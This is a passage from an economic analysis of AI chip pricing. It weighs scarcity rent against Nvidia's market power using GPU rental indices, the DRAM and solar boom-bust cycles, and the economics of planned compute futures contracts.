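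That rate is more than twice Silicon Data's figure for the H100 in the same month, although the two chips differ mainly in their memory. Much of the gap probably comes from differences between the indices, so it's safer to follow one index over time than to compare two. Michael Parekh's *SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine* (2026) reports rents from Ornn, an index firm that records completed rentals. By late November, Ornn's rent for the B300 had fallen 24% since mid-October, and its rents for the H200 and B200 had fallen 16% and about 9% since the start of November.

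The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a "sudden overhang of supply". In early December, SemiAnalysis reported that contract rents for the B300 and GB300 had fallen by 10% in November, the first monthly fall on record for most of those contracts. It still thought demand had held up. According to 华尔街见闻's *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026), SemiAnalysis's explanation was that five-year contracts had absorbed nearly all new chips for most of 2026, leaving so few for shorter contracts that the prices of those contracts became distorted. It said new supply was now bringing those prices back to a market-clearing level.

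The new supply comes from three sources. An Nvidia programme with several smaller cloud companies is adding more than 600 megawatts, mostly for contracts of one to three years. SpaceX is building up to 3 gigawatts and plans to rent out some of it on short terms. New US export rules left about 300 megawatts without tenants, because the owners could no longer rent it to their foreign customers. SemiAnalysis equates 50 megawatts with roughly 24,000 GB300 GPUs, so 300 megawatts would power about 144,000.

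SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, said that rents were falling only for clusters of up to about 5,000 GPUs and were rising for large clusters with fast connections between the chips. EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026) reports that the average rent SpaceX charged was still going up. Because SpaceX rents out GPUs, Musk would like customers to believe that rents are rising. But SpaceX was also looking for GB300s to rent for itself and would accept only chips that were already running, which suggests that it really was short of them.

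There are also signs of weaker demand. Phillips (2026) points out in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* that the prices AI companies charge for tokens had plunged while GPU rents rose. People used more AI, but their spending on it was growing much more slowly than before, and the businesses that used it most were slowing their spending fastest. AI developers can't keep paying higher rents if their own income stops growing, unless investors cover the difference.

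Extra supply and weaker demand both make chips less scarce, so it hardly matters for this comparison which one lowered the rents. Rents fell within weeks, and SpaceX gave up a premium of $3 to $5 an hour it had been charging small customers. That premium must have been mostly scarcity rent. SpaceX had some power over customers who couldn't find chips elsewhere, but lost it as soon as they could.

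Nvidia's own prices have not yet been tested this way, because it forecast its margins on 17 November, a week before the news about SpaceX, and its price increases take effect in early 2027. According to Parekh, the bank JPMorgan estimated in June that shipments of new AI chips would grow from 16.3 million in 2026 to 23.3 million in 2027. If rents keep falling and Nvidia's margin still stays near the 71–72% it forecast, the margin must come mainly from market power. If Nvidia has to cancel the increases or offer large discounts, more of the margin was scarcity rent than the evidence so far suggests.

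### Graphics cards after the mining booms

Nvidia has had shortages before, and they ended. Until September 2022, people could earn the cryptocurrency Ether by running calculations on graphics cards, or "mining". Whenever Ether rose in value, miners bought more of Nvidia and AMD's gaming cards.

In May 2021, the German website 3DCenter found shops charging about three times the list price for Nvidia's newest gaming cards. Cryptocurrency prices collapsed in the first half of 2022, and by that summer the cards sold for about their list price. In September, the cryptocurrency network Ethereum switched to a system that needs no mining. The shortage ended before the switch because miners had known for years that it was coming.

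The premium over the list price was a scarcity rent. Shops and resellers collected much of it, and it disappeared completely. Nvidia's own higher list prices lasted longer. The RTX 3080 launched in 2020 at a list price of $699. Its successor, the RTX 4080, launched at $1,199, two months after Ethereum mining ended. TSMC's newer manufacturing process had made the processor more expensive, though probably not by $500 a card. That price was too high, and in January 2024 Nvidia replaced the RTX 4080 with a slightly faster card at $999, which was still 43% more than the RTX 3080's list price.

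An earlier mining boom ended in a similar way. It left shops with unsold mid-range cards in 2018, but that September Nvidia priced the RTX 2080 at $699, $100 more than the GTX 1080 had cost at launch in 2016.

For the quarter to July 2022, during the glut, Nvidia reported gaming revenue 44% lower than in the quarter before and a gross margin of 43.5%, down from 65.5%. Without charges of about $1.3 billion, mostly for inventory the company didn't expect to sell, the margin would have been about 63–64%. Nvidia supported discounts on old cards, but it also shipped far fewer chips. As in the earlier demand example, holding back output is profitable only for a company with market power.

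The comparison with accelerators isn't perfect, because Google and Amazon can design their own chips, while people who play games have to choose between Nvidia, AMD and, since 2022, Intel. Nvidia may therefore find it harder to protect its margin on accelerators when the shortage ends.

Cryptocurrency mining returned in a new form in 2026 with Pearl, a coin that people mine by multiplying grids of numbers, the same operation that AI relies on. *The Usefulness Gap in Proof-of-Useful-Work* (Basu, 2026) measured its effect on rents on vast.ai, a marketplace where many owners rent out their GPUs. In the two weeks after the main mining software came out in May, rents for budget cards rose by 38%, and the share of those cards in use rose from about 57% to 94%.

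Some of that increase might have happened anyway, because demand for AI was growing. Basu used H100s and H200s as a comparison group, since they were too expensive for most Pearl miners. Rents for those chips rose by 15%. Subtracting this from 38% leaves 23 percentage points as the effect of mining.

The subtraction works only if both groups' rents would have risen equally without Pearl. Basu notes that prices had been stable for six months beforehand, which supports this assumption but doesn't prove it. Mining probably also raised rents in the comparison group a little, so the true effect could be more than 23 points. About 4% of the miners in Basu's sample seemed to be using data-centre chips, and some researchers who could no longer find a cheap card may have rented an H100 instead.

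The share of cards rented rose from 57% to 94% while rents rose 38%. Basu concludes that supply and price rose in almost equal proportion, as in a commodity market, but this treats an increase of 37 percentage points as a 37% increase. Customers rented about 65% more cards, so the quantity rose by about 1.7% for each 1% increase in rent. That ratio doesn't show whether the market is competitive. The number of independent owners on vast.ai is better evidence that it is. Even with no dominant seller driving the increase, a sudden rise in demand there raised rents by more than a third in two weeks.

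### Prices in China under export controls

US export controls reduce the number of Nvidia chips China can get, but they don't change what a chip costs to make or who sells it. Any price difference between China and other countries should therefore come mainly from scarcity, together with the expense and risk of smuggling.

In June 2023, Reuters found dealers in Shenzhen selling the A100, the chip before the H100, for about $20,000, double the usual price. In July 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that smuggled servers with B200s sold for about 50% more in China than in the United States. Nvidia had sold these chips at its normal prices, so the dealers collected the extra money.

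Some buyers of smuggled chips were willing to pay far more than Nvidia charged. But smugglers supply few chips, so they sell to the buyers who want them most. Nvidia could not sell millions of chips at the smugglers' prices.

Restricting sales doesn't always make chips expensive to rent. In September 2024, the *Financial Times* found small Chinese cloud companies renting out servers with eight A100s for about $6 an hour, when similar American companies charged about $10. China had stockpiled and smuggled enough of these older chips to meet demand. So even when a ban raises the purchase price, rents depend on the supply of chips in the country and the demand for them.

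### The method economists used for Californian electricity

None of these comparisons shows how much of Nvidia's margin comes from scarcity and how much from market power. In *Measuring Market Inefficiencies in California's Restructured Wholesale Electricity Market* (2002), Severin Borenstein, James Bushnell and Frank Wolak measured both parts for electricity by calculating what the price would have been if every seller had competed.

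Electricity became extremely expensive in California in the summer of 2000. Power companies could point to hot weather, costly natural gas and a lack of power stations. Critics accused them of holding back electricity to raise the price. To find out how much each explanation contributed, the three economists estimated the marginal cost of each gas-fired power station from its efficiency, the price of fuel and the price of pollution permits. They ranked the stations from cheapest to most expensive to run. For each hour, they worked out how much electricity these stations had to supply beyond what came from nuclear plants, dams and imports. They took the marginal cost of the last station needed as the competitive price. Power stations sometimes break down, so the economists repeated the calculation many times with random failures.

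In a simplified example, customers need 14,000 megawatt-hours in one hour. The cheap stations can supply 10,000 at $30 per megawatt-hour, and the next group supplies the other 4,000 at $50. In a competitive market, every station would be paid $50 per megawatt-hour. If the actual price is $90, customers pay $1.26 million, which divides as follows.

| Where the money goes | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
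| Cost of producing the electricity | 10,000 × $30 + 4,000 × $50 | $500,000 |
| Rent that cheap stations would earn even with competition | 10,000 × ($50 − $30) | $200,000 |
| Market power | 14,000 × ($90 − $50) | $560,000 |

Borenstein, Bushnell and Wolak found that spending on California's wholesale electricity rose from $2.04 billion in the summer of 1999 to $8.98 billion a year later. Higher production costs explained 21% of the increase and competitive rents explained 20%. The shortage and the fuel costs were real, but the other 59%, or about $4.1 billion, came from market power, which let sellers charge more than a competitive market would have allowed.

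A version for accelerators would need much more information than anyone outside the industry has. Regulators knew a lot about each Californian power station, and gas prices were public. For chips, an economist would need to know how many usable wafers, memory stacks and packages suppliers could make in each quarter, and what Nvidia paid for them. Marginal cost would also have to include the profit a company gives up when it uses scarce memory in one chip instead of another. For an H200, that forgone profit may be several times the production cost. The economist would also have to subtract from the actual prices the value of the investments and guarantees that Nvidia gives some customers.

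Demand would be the hardest thing to measure. In most hours, California had at least one power station to spare, so costs alone determined the competitive price of electricity. But when every chip factory is full, the competitive price depends on what buyers will pay for the last available chip.

On the earlier estimate, Nvidia would have to raise its prices by 11–31% to eliminate the excess demand for its chips. By this rough calculation, a B200 that sells for $35,000 would have a competitive price of $39,000 to $46,000. By the Californian method, market power would therefore add nothing to the current price, even though Nvidia earns more than $28,000 above production cost on each chip.

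That result takes the number of chips as given. Competing companies might have ordered more packaging and memory several years ago, which would make today's competitive price lower. A fuller benchmark would have to estimate how much capacity they would have built, what it would have cost and how much the extra chips would have reduced the price. It could then attribute to market power any part of today's shortage caused by a dominant buyer ordering too little.

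To estimate demand, economists look for a change in supply that has nothing to do with how much customers want the product. The American export rules may have provided one in November 2026, when they put about 300 megawatts of capacity back on the market. If nothing else had changed, the fall in rents would have shown how much cheaper chips must become for customers to rent the extra capacity. But SpaceX and Nvidia's partners were adding capacity at the same time. An economist would need to know how many chips each of them rented out, on what terms and in which month, but the published indices give only prices.

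## How price behaves when a chip is already a commodity

DRAM, the standard working memory of computers, has been a commodity for decades, so its history shows how competition between sellers of interchangeable chips affects the gap between price and cost. According to Evertiq's *Memory boom* (2026), the American memory maker Micron had a gross margin of 87% in the quarter to August 2026, higher than Nvidia's 74.8% in the quarter to October. Three years earlier, Micron was selling memory for less than it cost to make.

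### Why one memory chip can replace another

DRAM, the main working memory in computers, is made to standards published by an industry body called JEDEC. The standard for each generation, such as DDR5, fixes the voltages, the timing and the position of the contacts, so a computer maker can swap a Samsung module for one from Micron without redesigning anything. The high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in AI accelerators also follows JEDEC standards, but it is less interchangeable because Nvidia tests each supplier's stacks with its own chips before buying them.

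Most DRAM is sold at contract prices, which large buyers such as cloud and PC companies negotiate with the makers every month or quarter. Traders and smaller companies buy the rest on the spot market, where prices change daily. Spot prices usually change direction first, because makers sell their surplus there in a glut and buyers who have run out go there in a shortage. Contract prices follow at the next negotiation.

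Three companies make most of the world's DRAM. In the third quarter of 2026, Samsung had 37.8% of sales, SK Hynix 28.7% and Micron 20.6%, according to Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026). About twenty companies made DRAM in the mid-1990s, but each slump drove some out of business. Germany's Qimonda became insolvent in 2009. Japan's Elpida filed for bankruptcy in 2012, and Micron bought it. A new factory costs more than $10 billion, so few companies have tried to enter since. The main exception is CXMT, a Chinese company founded in 2016, which now has about 9% of the market.

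### How a shortage turns into a glut

A memory factory takes two to three years to build, and most of the cycle follows from that delay.

When demand rises unexpectedly, the makers have nothing extra to sell. Buyers can't easily use less memory in products they have already designed, so they bid up the price, and some order more than they need in case deliveries fall short. The makers see high profits and all expand at once. The new factories open at about the same time, often after buyers have filled their warehouses or the economy has slowed, and the makers end up with more memory than buyers want.

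The price can then fall below the full cost of production. If a chip costs $3 to make, with $2 covering its share of the factory and $1 covering materials, power and labour, then selling it for $1.50 shows up in the maker's accounts as a $1.50 loss. But the factory money is already spent, and the chip still sells for 50 cents more than its materials, power and labour cost, so the maker keeps producing until the price gets close to $1. As losses grow, makers cancel equipment orders and postpone factories while demand for memory continues to rise, and a year or two later there is another shortage.

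Micron's building plans give an idea of how long new supply will take to arrive this time. Prices began to surge in the second half of 2025. Micron's first new factory in Idaho should start producing in mid-2027, and its second Idaho factory and its expansions in Japan and Singapore should follow in late 2028. Its first New York factory will not produce wafers until 2030.

### From the slump of 2022–23 to the surge of 2025–26

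People bought fewer computers and phones in 2022, after the pandemic boom, and memory prices had their largest drop since 2008 (Kim, *'Earnings Shock' SK Hynix*). SK Hynix, which had once earned over 6.4 trillion won in a quarter, lost 1.7 trillion in the last quarter of 2022. The next quarter, it lost 3.4 trillion won on revenue of 5.1 trillion, so its sales covered only 60% of its costs (TechPowerUp, 2023). Its operating loss for the whole of 2023 was about 7.7 trillion won (SK Hynix, 2024).

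SK Hynix responded by planning to halve its investment in 2023, and Samsung reduced production that spring. The makers then shifted factory space to HBM, which needs roughly three times as much wafer area per bit as ordinary DRAM. That left little spare capacity when AI companies started buying large amounts of ordinary memory too.

DRAM sales reached about $200 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 369% more than a year earlier, according to figures from the research firm Counterpoint reported in 박 (2026), *中 CXMT, 3분기 D램 점유율 9%…1년 만에 두 배 가까이 성장*. The quantity sold rose only about 4%. If both increases are measured from a year earlier, the average price rose to about four and a half times its previous level. It reached $1.90 per gigabit, or about $15 per gigabyte. At that price, 16 gigabytes of memory for a laptop cost around $240, up from about $54.

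DRAM contract prices rose by about 80% in the second quarter and 40% in the third, according to 东方财富网's *机构：预估Q4 DRAM合约价环比涨20%* (2026). Together those increases would multiply a price by about 2.5, but the makers' revenue only doubled over the same two quarters, even though they shipped more memory. Many buyers must therefore have paid less than the quoted increases suggest. Large cloud companies have signed multi-year agreements whose price ceilings now apply to nearly half of all purchases.

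| Maker | Share of DRAM sales, third quarter of 2026 | Result in an earlier, weaker market | Latest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix | 28.7% | Operating margin of −67%, first quarter of 2023 | Operating margin of 80%, third quarter of 2026 |
| Micron | 20.6% | Gross margin of about −9%, year to August 2023 | Gross margin of 87%, quarter to August 2026 |
| CXMT | 9% | Loss of 5.3 billion yuan, first nine months of 2025 | Gross margin of 89.5%, third quarter of 2026 |

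SK Hynix's latest margin is from Nam (2026), *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*, and CXMT's results are from 杨 (2026), *长鑫科技前三季净利1320.4亿元*.

The same three companies led the market in the slump and in the surge, so a change in the number of sellers can't explain why their margins moved so far. Scarcity explains it much better. The clearest case is CXMT, which has a small market share and technology behind that of the three leaders, yet sold memory in the third quarter for more than nine times its direct cost. Applying the Lerner rule to that margin would wrongly suggest that CXMT has more market power than Nvidia.

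Interchangeable memory has become more profitable than specialised memory such as HBM. HBM sales nearly doubled in a year, but sales of DDR, the ordinary memory in PCs and servers, rose sixfold, according to 凤凰网's *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026). HBM prices rose more slowly because makers typically agree them a year ahead. Micron expects large HBM price increases to narrow the profitability gap in 2027, according to 박's *마이크론, 4분기 매출 73조…1년 새 4.8배 '사상 최대'* (2026).

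Three large sellers could also be raising the price by holding back output. Han (2026) writes in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* that makers are restricting shipments, and that industry sources expect supply from the leading companies to shrink by 30–50% for two to three quarters. That can't be true of all DRAM, because the research firm TrendForce expects total shipments to grow in the fourth quarter. Some buyers probably are getting far less, because the makers are moving capacity from PCs and phones to servers, as 蘇 (2026) explains in *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲*. But a competitive seller would also send its chips to the customers who pay most, so this shift alone isn't evidence of market power. The makers don't seem to be hoarding memory either, since their stocks were at historic lows in the second quarter, according to Evertiq's *DRAM industry revenue surges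 59.5% in Q2 as supply lags demand* (2026).

It is harder to judge whether the makers have built too few factories. Each had good reason to fear another glut after 2023, but each also profits when the others build less.

### How long the high prices may last

TrendForce expects DRAM prices to keep rising, but more slowly. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) reports that it forecasts an increase of 10–15% for general-purpose DRAM in the fourth quarter of 2026, shrinking to 0–5% a quarter in the second half of 2027. Compounded, TrendForce's quarterly forecasts would leave the price at the end of 2027 about 20–50% above its level in the third quarter of 2026. For HBM4, the newest generation, TrendForce expects $3 to $5.50 per gigabit in 2027, or $24–44 per gigabyte. Epoch AI assumed $14–17 per gigabyte for the B200, whose memory was already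 its most expensive part.

SK Hynix expects the shortage to last through 2030, and Micron says it can't see when supply will catch up. Both companies benefit if customers believe this and sign long contracts. Micron also expects the industry's shipments to grow by a little over 20% in both 2027 and 2028, which would bring 2028 shipments to about one and a half times the 2026 level. Whether that is enough depends mainly on the cloud companies. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) puts DRAM and storage memory at 47% of the largest cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027. Buyers who spend that much on memory have a strong reason to find ways to use less.

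Long contracts may soften the next slump. SK Hynix has committed more than half of its 2027 and 2028 capacity under such contracts. Micron has signed 26 "take-or-pay" agreements, under which customers must pay whether or not they want the memory. It has received promises worth $32 billion, mostly as cash deposits, and expects the agreements to bring in more than 35% of its revenue through 2030. The rest of its sales would still be exposed to a fall in price.

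### Price fixing among sellers of identical goods

Sellers of interchangeable products can still collude on price. From April 1999 to June 2002, several DRAM makers secretly agreed on what to charge large American computer companies, including Dell, Apple and IBM. The US Department of Justice's *Samsung Agrees to Plead Guilty and to Pay $300 Million Criminal Fine* (2005) describes how they met to discuss prices for particular customers, quoted the agreed prices, and exchanged sales information to check that everyone kept to the agreement.

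Samsung paid a fine of $300 million, Hynix (now SK Hynix) $185 million, Infineon $160 million and Elpida $84 million. By March 2006, the US Department of Justice had also charged 12 individuals. Executives from Samsung, Hynix and Infineon accepted prison terms of four to eight months. A Micron sales manager admitted withholding and altering documents, but Micron avoided a fine by cooperating. The European Commission fined nine makers a further €331 million in 2010.

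Identical products may make price fixing easier, because the companies only have to agree on one price and can quickly notice when one of them undercuts it. Rivals selling different accelerators would also have to agree on how much each chip's speed, memory and software was worth.

Fixing prices probably made DRAM more expensive than it would otherwise have been, but the conspirators could not prevent a glut or keep the price high during one. In 2001, in the middle of the conspiracy, the industry's revenue fell by more than half.

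American courts dismissed a lawsuit that accused Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron of colluding to restrict supply in 2016 and 2017, because the evidence was also consistent with each company watching the others and deciding for itself. When there are only three sellers, holding back supply independently can limit competition and raise prices without breaking the law.

### DRAM's price over the long run

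The price of memory has fallen despite all this. In *Trends in DRAM price per gigabyte* (2020), the research group AI Impacts found that it fell about tenfold every five years between 1957 and 2020, or 37% a year. Since 2010, however, the decline had slowed to 15% a year, or about tenfold every 14 years. Part of the reason is that engineers have found it increasingly difficult to shrink the capacitors, each of which must hold enough charge for the chip to read it reliably. The smaller number of competitors may also have contributed.

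The surge has since raised the price of a gigabyte to $15, roughly what it cost in shops in 2010, before adjusting for inflation. The price therefore shows almost no decline from 2010 to the third quarter of 2026, but a decline of about 9% a year if the measurement stops a year earlier. A fair measurement has to compare similar points in the cycle.

Over a full cycle, competition tends to bring the price back to the cost of the marginal supplier, the most expensive producer whose output buyers still need. As a rough check, from the slump of 2019 to the slump of 2023 SK Hynix earned about 19 trillion won in operating profit on 179 trillion won of revenue, a margin of 11%. Adding 2018, a boom year, raises the margin to 18%. Investors who finance such expensive and risky factories might reasonably expect a margin in that range.

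The present boom doesn't fit this pattern as well. SK Hynix earned 83 trillion won in the third quarter of 2026 alone, more than four times its total for those five years. Even a slump much worse than the last one would not offset that profit. Competition can force the price back to cost once there is enough capacity, but it doesn't refund the extra that buyers paid during the shortage.

### Solar panels and the price umbrella

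Solar panels have had a similar history. Most contain polysilicon, a highly purified form of silicon. After Germany increased its solar subsidies in 2004, demand for polysilicon grew faster than producers could build plants. Its spot price rose from about $30 per kilogram to more than $400 in 2008. Panels then needed roughly 9 grams per watt, so at the spot price the silicon would have cost $3.60 per watt, nearly as much as a finished panel. Panel makers stayed in business only because they bought most of their silicon on cheaper long-term contracts.

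Panel prices hardly fell between 2004 and 2008, although manufacturers were learning to use and waste less silicon. The American company First Solar makes panels without polysilicon, so the progress is clearer in its costs, which fell from over $3 per watt in 2004 to under $1 at the end of 2008. Its customers were still paying more than $2 per watt, because the polysilicon shortage kept competing panels expensive.

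New polysilicon plants then opened just as the financial crisis and a cut in Spanish subsidies reduced demand. By the end of 2012, polysilicon cost less than $20 per kilogram and panels less than $1 per watt, about a quarter of their 2008 price. Many manufacturers failed, including Germany's Q-Cells.

Long contracts did not protect everyone. The German panel maker SolarWorld had agreed to buy polysilicon from the American producer Hemlock at prices fixed before the collapse. When SolarWorld stopped buying, Hemlock sued, and in 2016 a court awarded it $793 million. SolarWorld filed for insolvency the next year. Buyers could also break their take-or-pay agreements with the memory makers, though large cloud companies are much better able to pay than SolarWorld was.

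The Boston Consulting Group had described this price pattern decades earlier, in *Perspectives on Experience* (1968). It observed that the cost of making a product often falls by 20–30% each time the total quantity ever produced doubles, but that prices don't always follow. A leading company may keep its price high while its costs fall, which the consultants called a price umbrella because it shelters less efficient companies. The growing margin attracts more of them. Eventually a company cuts prices to win customers, and a "shakeout" follows in which the price falls much faster than cost. After that, price and cost decline together.

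The table shows an invented product whose cost falls by 20% with each doubling.

| Doublings of total output | Leader's cost | Price | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $80 | $100 | 20% |
| 3 | $41 | $100 | 59% |
| 4 | $33 | $41 | 20% |
| 5 | $26 | $33 | 20% |

During the shakeout, between the third and fourth doublings, the price falls by 59% but the cost falls by only 20%. Most of the price drop comes from a shrinking margin and can't be repeated, so a forecast that assumed the price would keep falling at that rate would be far too low.

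Scarce polysilicon maintained the price umbrella in solar, whereas the consultants were thinking mainly of a leader's decision about price, but both produce the same pattern on a price chart. In DRAM today, CXMT and Taiwan's smaller makers are benefiting from a similar umbrella. Nanya, one of the Taiwanese makers, increased its revenue by 60% in the third quarter, partly by making older kinds of memory that the leaders are abandoning. Zhang (2026) reports in *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* that CXMT's chief executive attributed its growth to added capacity as well as higher prices.

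High profits lead to competition and a shakeout only if newcomers can make something that customers accept as a substitute. Intel kept gross margins of around 60% for most of two decades because hardly any other company could sell processors that ran the same software.

### Where accelerators differ from memory

Even if accelerators became interchangeable, their prices would probably not move exactly like DRAM prices, partly because accelerators become obsolete faster. DDR4 memory went on sale in 2014 and still sells in 2026, so a maker can store some of it through a slump. A company with unsold Blackwell chips would soon have to compete with Rubin, which does more than twice as much work for the same power. It would have to sell quickly, so a glut could push prices down even faster than in memory.

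Accelerators also cost more to design. A DRAM chip consists mostly of one small circuit repeated billions of times, whereas an accelerator combines many kinds of circuit and needs its own software. Nvidia spent an estimated $7.4 billion on research in its October quarter, while CXMT spent 4.2 billion yuan, or about $0.6 billion, in the third quarter.

CXMT's accounts also show that research takes a larger share of revenue when prices are low. CXMT spent about 20% of its revenue on research in the first nine months of 2025 and 4% in the same months of 2026, even though the amount it spent was much higher in 2026. If Nvidia sold the same number of chips at a third of the price, its current research spending would go from about 6% of revenue to 19%. A price war among accelerator designers could therefore force them to cut research well before the price fell to the cost of the parts.

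Memory makers own their factories, while Nvidia pays other companies to make its chips. In a glut, a chip designer with no purchase commitments could order fewer chips instead of selling them at a loss, and TSMC could use some of the idle equipment to make phone processors. That should keep accelerator prices from falling as far below full cost as DRAM prices do. But Nvidia's $390 billion of purchase commitments weaken that protection and put it closer to the position of a memory maker with an idle factory.

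## How far computing power is becoming a commodity

A computer maker can replace one company's DRAM with another's, and Foyle's tenfold estimate assumes that accelerators could become commodities in the same way. *The new currency for the AI economy*, by CME Group, an American company that runs futures exchanges, also calls computing "a vital 21st-century commodity", but there the word means something whose price people can trade, and CME wants them to trade the rental price of Nvidia's chips.

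These two changes would put pressure on different companies. If AMD's and Google's chips became interchangeable with Nvidia's, Nvidia would have to compete on price. If only rented chip hours became interchangeable, cloud companies would compete harder with one another but would still buy most of their chips from Nvidia.

A market in rented hours is already forming, while interchangeable accelerators are much further off.

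### What would make chips interchangeable

Buyers can treat goods as interchangeable if the goods share a unit of measurement, their quality is comparable, and switching between them doesn't mean redoing other work. A commodity market also needs enough sellers that none controls the price. Hours of computing on a single model of Nvidia chip come much closer to meeting these conditions than chips from different makers do.

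| Requirement | Chips from different makers | Hours on one Nvidia model |
|---|---|---|
| Standard unit | Several rival units | The GPU-hour |
| Comparable quality | Depends on the task | Similar chips, but different networks, locations and contract terms |
| Portable software | Some programs need rewriting | Most programs run unchanged |
| Many sellers | Nvidia has over 80% of the market | Many cloud companies, a few of them very large |

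Computing has too many candidates for a standard unit. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) identifies at least five different uses of the name "standard compute unit" alone. CME and the data company Silicon Data define theirs as one hour of 16-bit arithmetic on an H100 and use preset coefficients to convert other chips. The Chinese company DataCanvas bills customers in a unit of 312 TFLOP/s of 16-bit arithmetic for an hour. At its peak of about 990 TFLOP/s, an H100 supplies a little over three of those units every hour.

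The H100 and H200 have the same peak arithmetic speed, so a unit that measures only arithmetic rates them equally. But the H200 reads its memory about 1.4 times as fast, and customers pay more for it.

Li and colleagues rated several chips twice, once from manufacturers' data sheets and once with values calibrated from experience. The two ratings differed by about 10% for the H200, 31% for Huawei's Ascend 910B and 74% for AMD's MI300X. Outsiders can't reproduce the calibrated values from data sheets, and Li and colleagues are promoting their own unit. Still, if two reasonable methods can give ratings 74% apart for the same chip, buyers and sellers will struggle to agree on how many H100s it is worth.

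Customers use the same chip in very different ways, which is a deeper obstacle to making computing power a commodity. McDougall, Scott and Sankaralingam (2026), in *Agora*, ran eight language models on one server with eight B200 chips, varying the length of the text and the number of simultaneous requests. They measured how heavily each job used the chips' arithmetic units, their memory and the connections between them. Use of a single resource varied by a factor of up to 45 between jobs.

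Reading a long prompt, for example, keeps a chip's arithmetic units busy, whereas during the writing of an answer they mostly wait for data from memory. Suppose one company's chip does twice as much arithmetic as another's but has equally fast memory. It could replace two of the other chips for reading prompts but only one for writing answers, so no fixed exchange rate between the chips would suit both jobs.

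McDougall and colleagues propose charging for the resources a job uses. A customer would pay 25% of the normal hourly rate for holding the chip, plus 25% for average use of each of the three resources, so an average customer's bill wouldn't change. Someone who used half the average amount of everything would pay 62.5%, and no bill could exceed 150%. This would tie prices more closely to use, but large cloud companies have little reason to adopt it. In the simulations, a provider that already served over 60% of its potential market gained revenue in only 10% of cases, compared with 86% for one that served 15–30%.

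### Quality, software and sellers

Two chips of the same model can also perform differently. In *Not All GPUs Are Created Equal* (2022), Sinha, Guliani and colleagues tested more than 90% of the GPUs at five American computing centres. Performance varied by 8% on average among supposedly identical chips, and by up to 22% in some tests. The slowest chips took 1.5 times as long as the typical one. Those centres owned their chips, which were older than the H100, so the figures may not hold for today's rented ones. Any such differences matter most for large AI jobs, because chips that work together often have to wait for the slowest.

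A chip's surroundings probably matter more. A thousand B200s can train a large model efficiently if a fast network connects them, but not if they are scattered among small data centres. In August 2026 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets, issued its *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts*. The request notes that computing prices can differ dramatically between providers, regions and types of contract. The CFTC's preliminary view is that computing may not yet be interchangeable, standardised or widely traded enough to resemble the commodities that usually underlie futures.

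Computing hours also can't be stored, so an hour that nobody rents is lost. That makes prices more volatile but doesn't rule out a futures market, since electricity has the same problem and people have traded electricity futures for decades.

The difference between the two meanings of "commodity" is clearest in software. CUDA keeps accelerators from becoming interchangeable by making it expensive to leave Nvidia, but it helps rented hours become interchangeable by making it easy to move from one cloud company's H100s to another's.

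Customers could get around the software problem by buying tokens from an AI company instead of renting chips. Xing (2026), in *AI Token Futures Market*, argues that someone who sends a question to a model cares about the quality and speed of the answer, not about which GPU produced it. The AI company would then handle the move to cheaper chips, and its customers wouldn't have to change anything. But Xing finds that prices for tokens of similar capability can differ more than tenfold between companies, which suggests that customers don't yet regard the tokens as equivalent.

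### Why the rental indices disagree

A commodity market needs a price that buyers and sellers both accept. Several companies now publish indices of GPU rents, but in late 2026 their figures for the same chip, the B200, ranged from $6.62 to $8.92 an hour, with the highest 35% above the lowest.

The publishers collect different prices. Silicon Data's indices for the planned CME contracts cover on-demand rents at "neoclouds", cloud companies that specialise in GPUs, but not at hyperscalers. Ornn records completed rentals, which excludes advertised prices that nobody pays. Platts, the S&P business whose price assessments are widely used in oil contracts, launched its own GPU rental price on 1 December. Its employees assess oil prices from bids, offers and completed deals.

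SemiAnalysis uses the widest range of sources. According to its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, it collects prices from hyperscalers, neoclouds, marketplaces and resellers, and reduces them to one price per provider each hour. It then averages these prices, giving hyperscalers more weight. It rejects implausible jumps in a provider's price and, for a limited time, replaces a missing price with the provider's last one. For the H100 only, it also includes contract prices from its own surveys.

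The weight an index gives hyperscalers could by itself explain a gap as large as the one in the B200 readings. If neoclouds charge $6.62 an hour and a hyperscaler charges $14.24, Amazon's price in June, an index of neoclouds alone would read $6.62, and one that gave the hyperscaler a 30% weight would read about $8.91. The actual weights are not public. Differences in timing and contract length must also contribute. Variation in chip quality is a less likely explanation, because it would mostly average out over thousands of chips.

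An index can also fail to reflect a shortage. SemiAnalysis' composite price for the H100 was $2.84 in October 2025 and $2.80 in March 2026. Over the same months, one-year contracts became almost 40% more expensive, and on-demand H100s sold out. Posted prices, especially at hyperscalers, probably changed much less than the terms customers could negotiate. Once a chip has sold out, its posted price is no longer a reliable guide to what a customer would have to pay for one.

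Each index may be useful for a different purpose. On-demand prices suit a researcher who needs eight GPUs for a weekend, but not a lender to a cloud company with five-year contracts. A futures contract, however, has to settle against one index, and the choice of index determines who gains and who loses.

### The planned futures contracts

In a futures contract, two parties agree today on a price for trading something at a later date. If the contract is cash-settled, nobody delivers anything when it ends, and the losing side pays the other the difference between the agreed price and the market price.

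CME plans to list two compute futures contracts on its New York Mercantile Exchange (NYMEX), one for the H100 and one for the B200. According to CME Group's *Initial Listing of Two (2) Compute Futures Contracts* (2026), each contract covers 730 GPU-hours, or one GPU running for about a month, and settles in cash. The minimum price movement is one cent per GPU-hour, or $7.30 per contract. Traders could trade contracts for any of the next 36 months. Listing the two chips separately lets CME avoid deciding how many H100s a B200 is worth.

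Suppose an AI start-up will need 1,000 B200s for a month next year and fears that rental prices will rise. It buys 1,000 contracts, covering 730,000 GPU-hours, at a hypothetical $7 per GPU-hour. When the month comes, it rents the chips from a cloud company at the market price, and the contracts settle.

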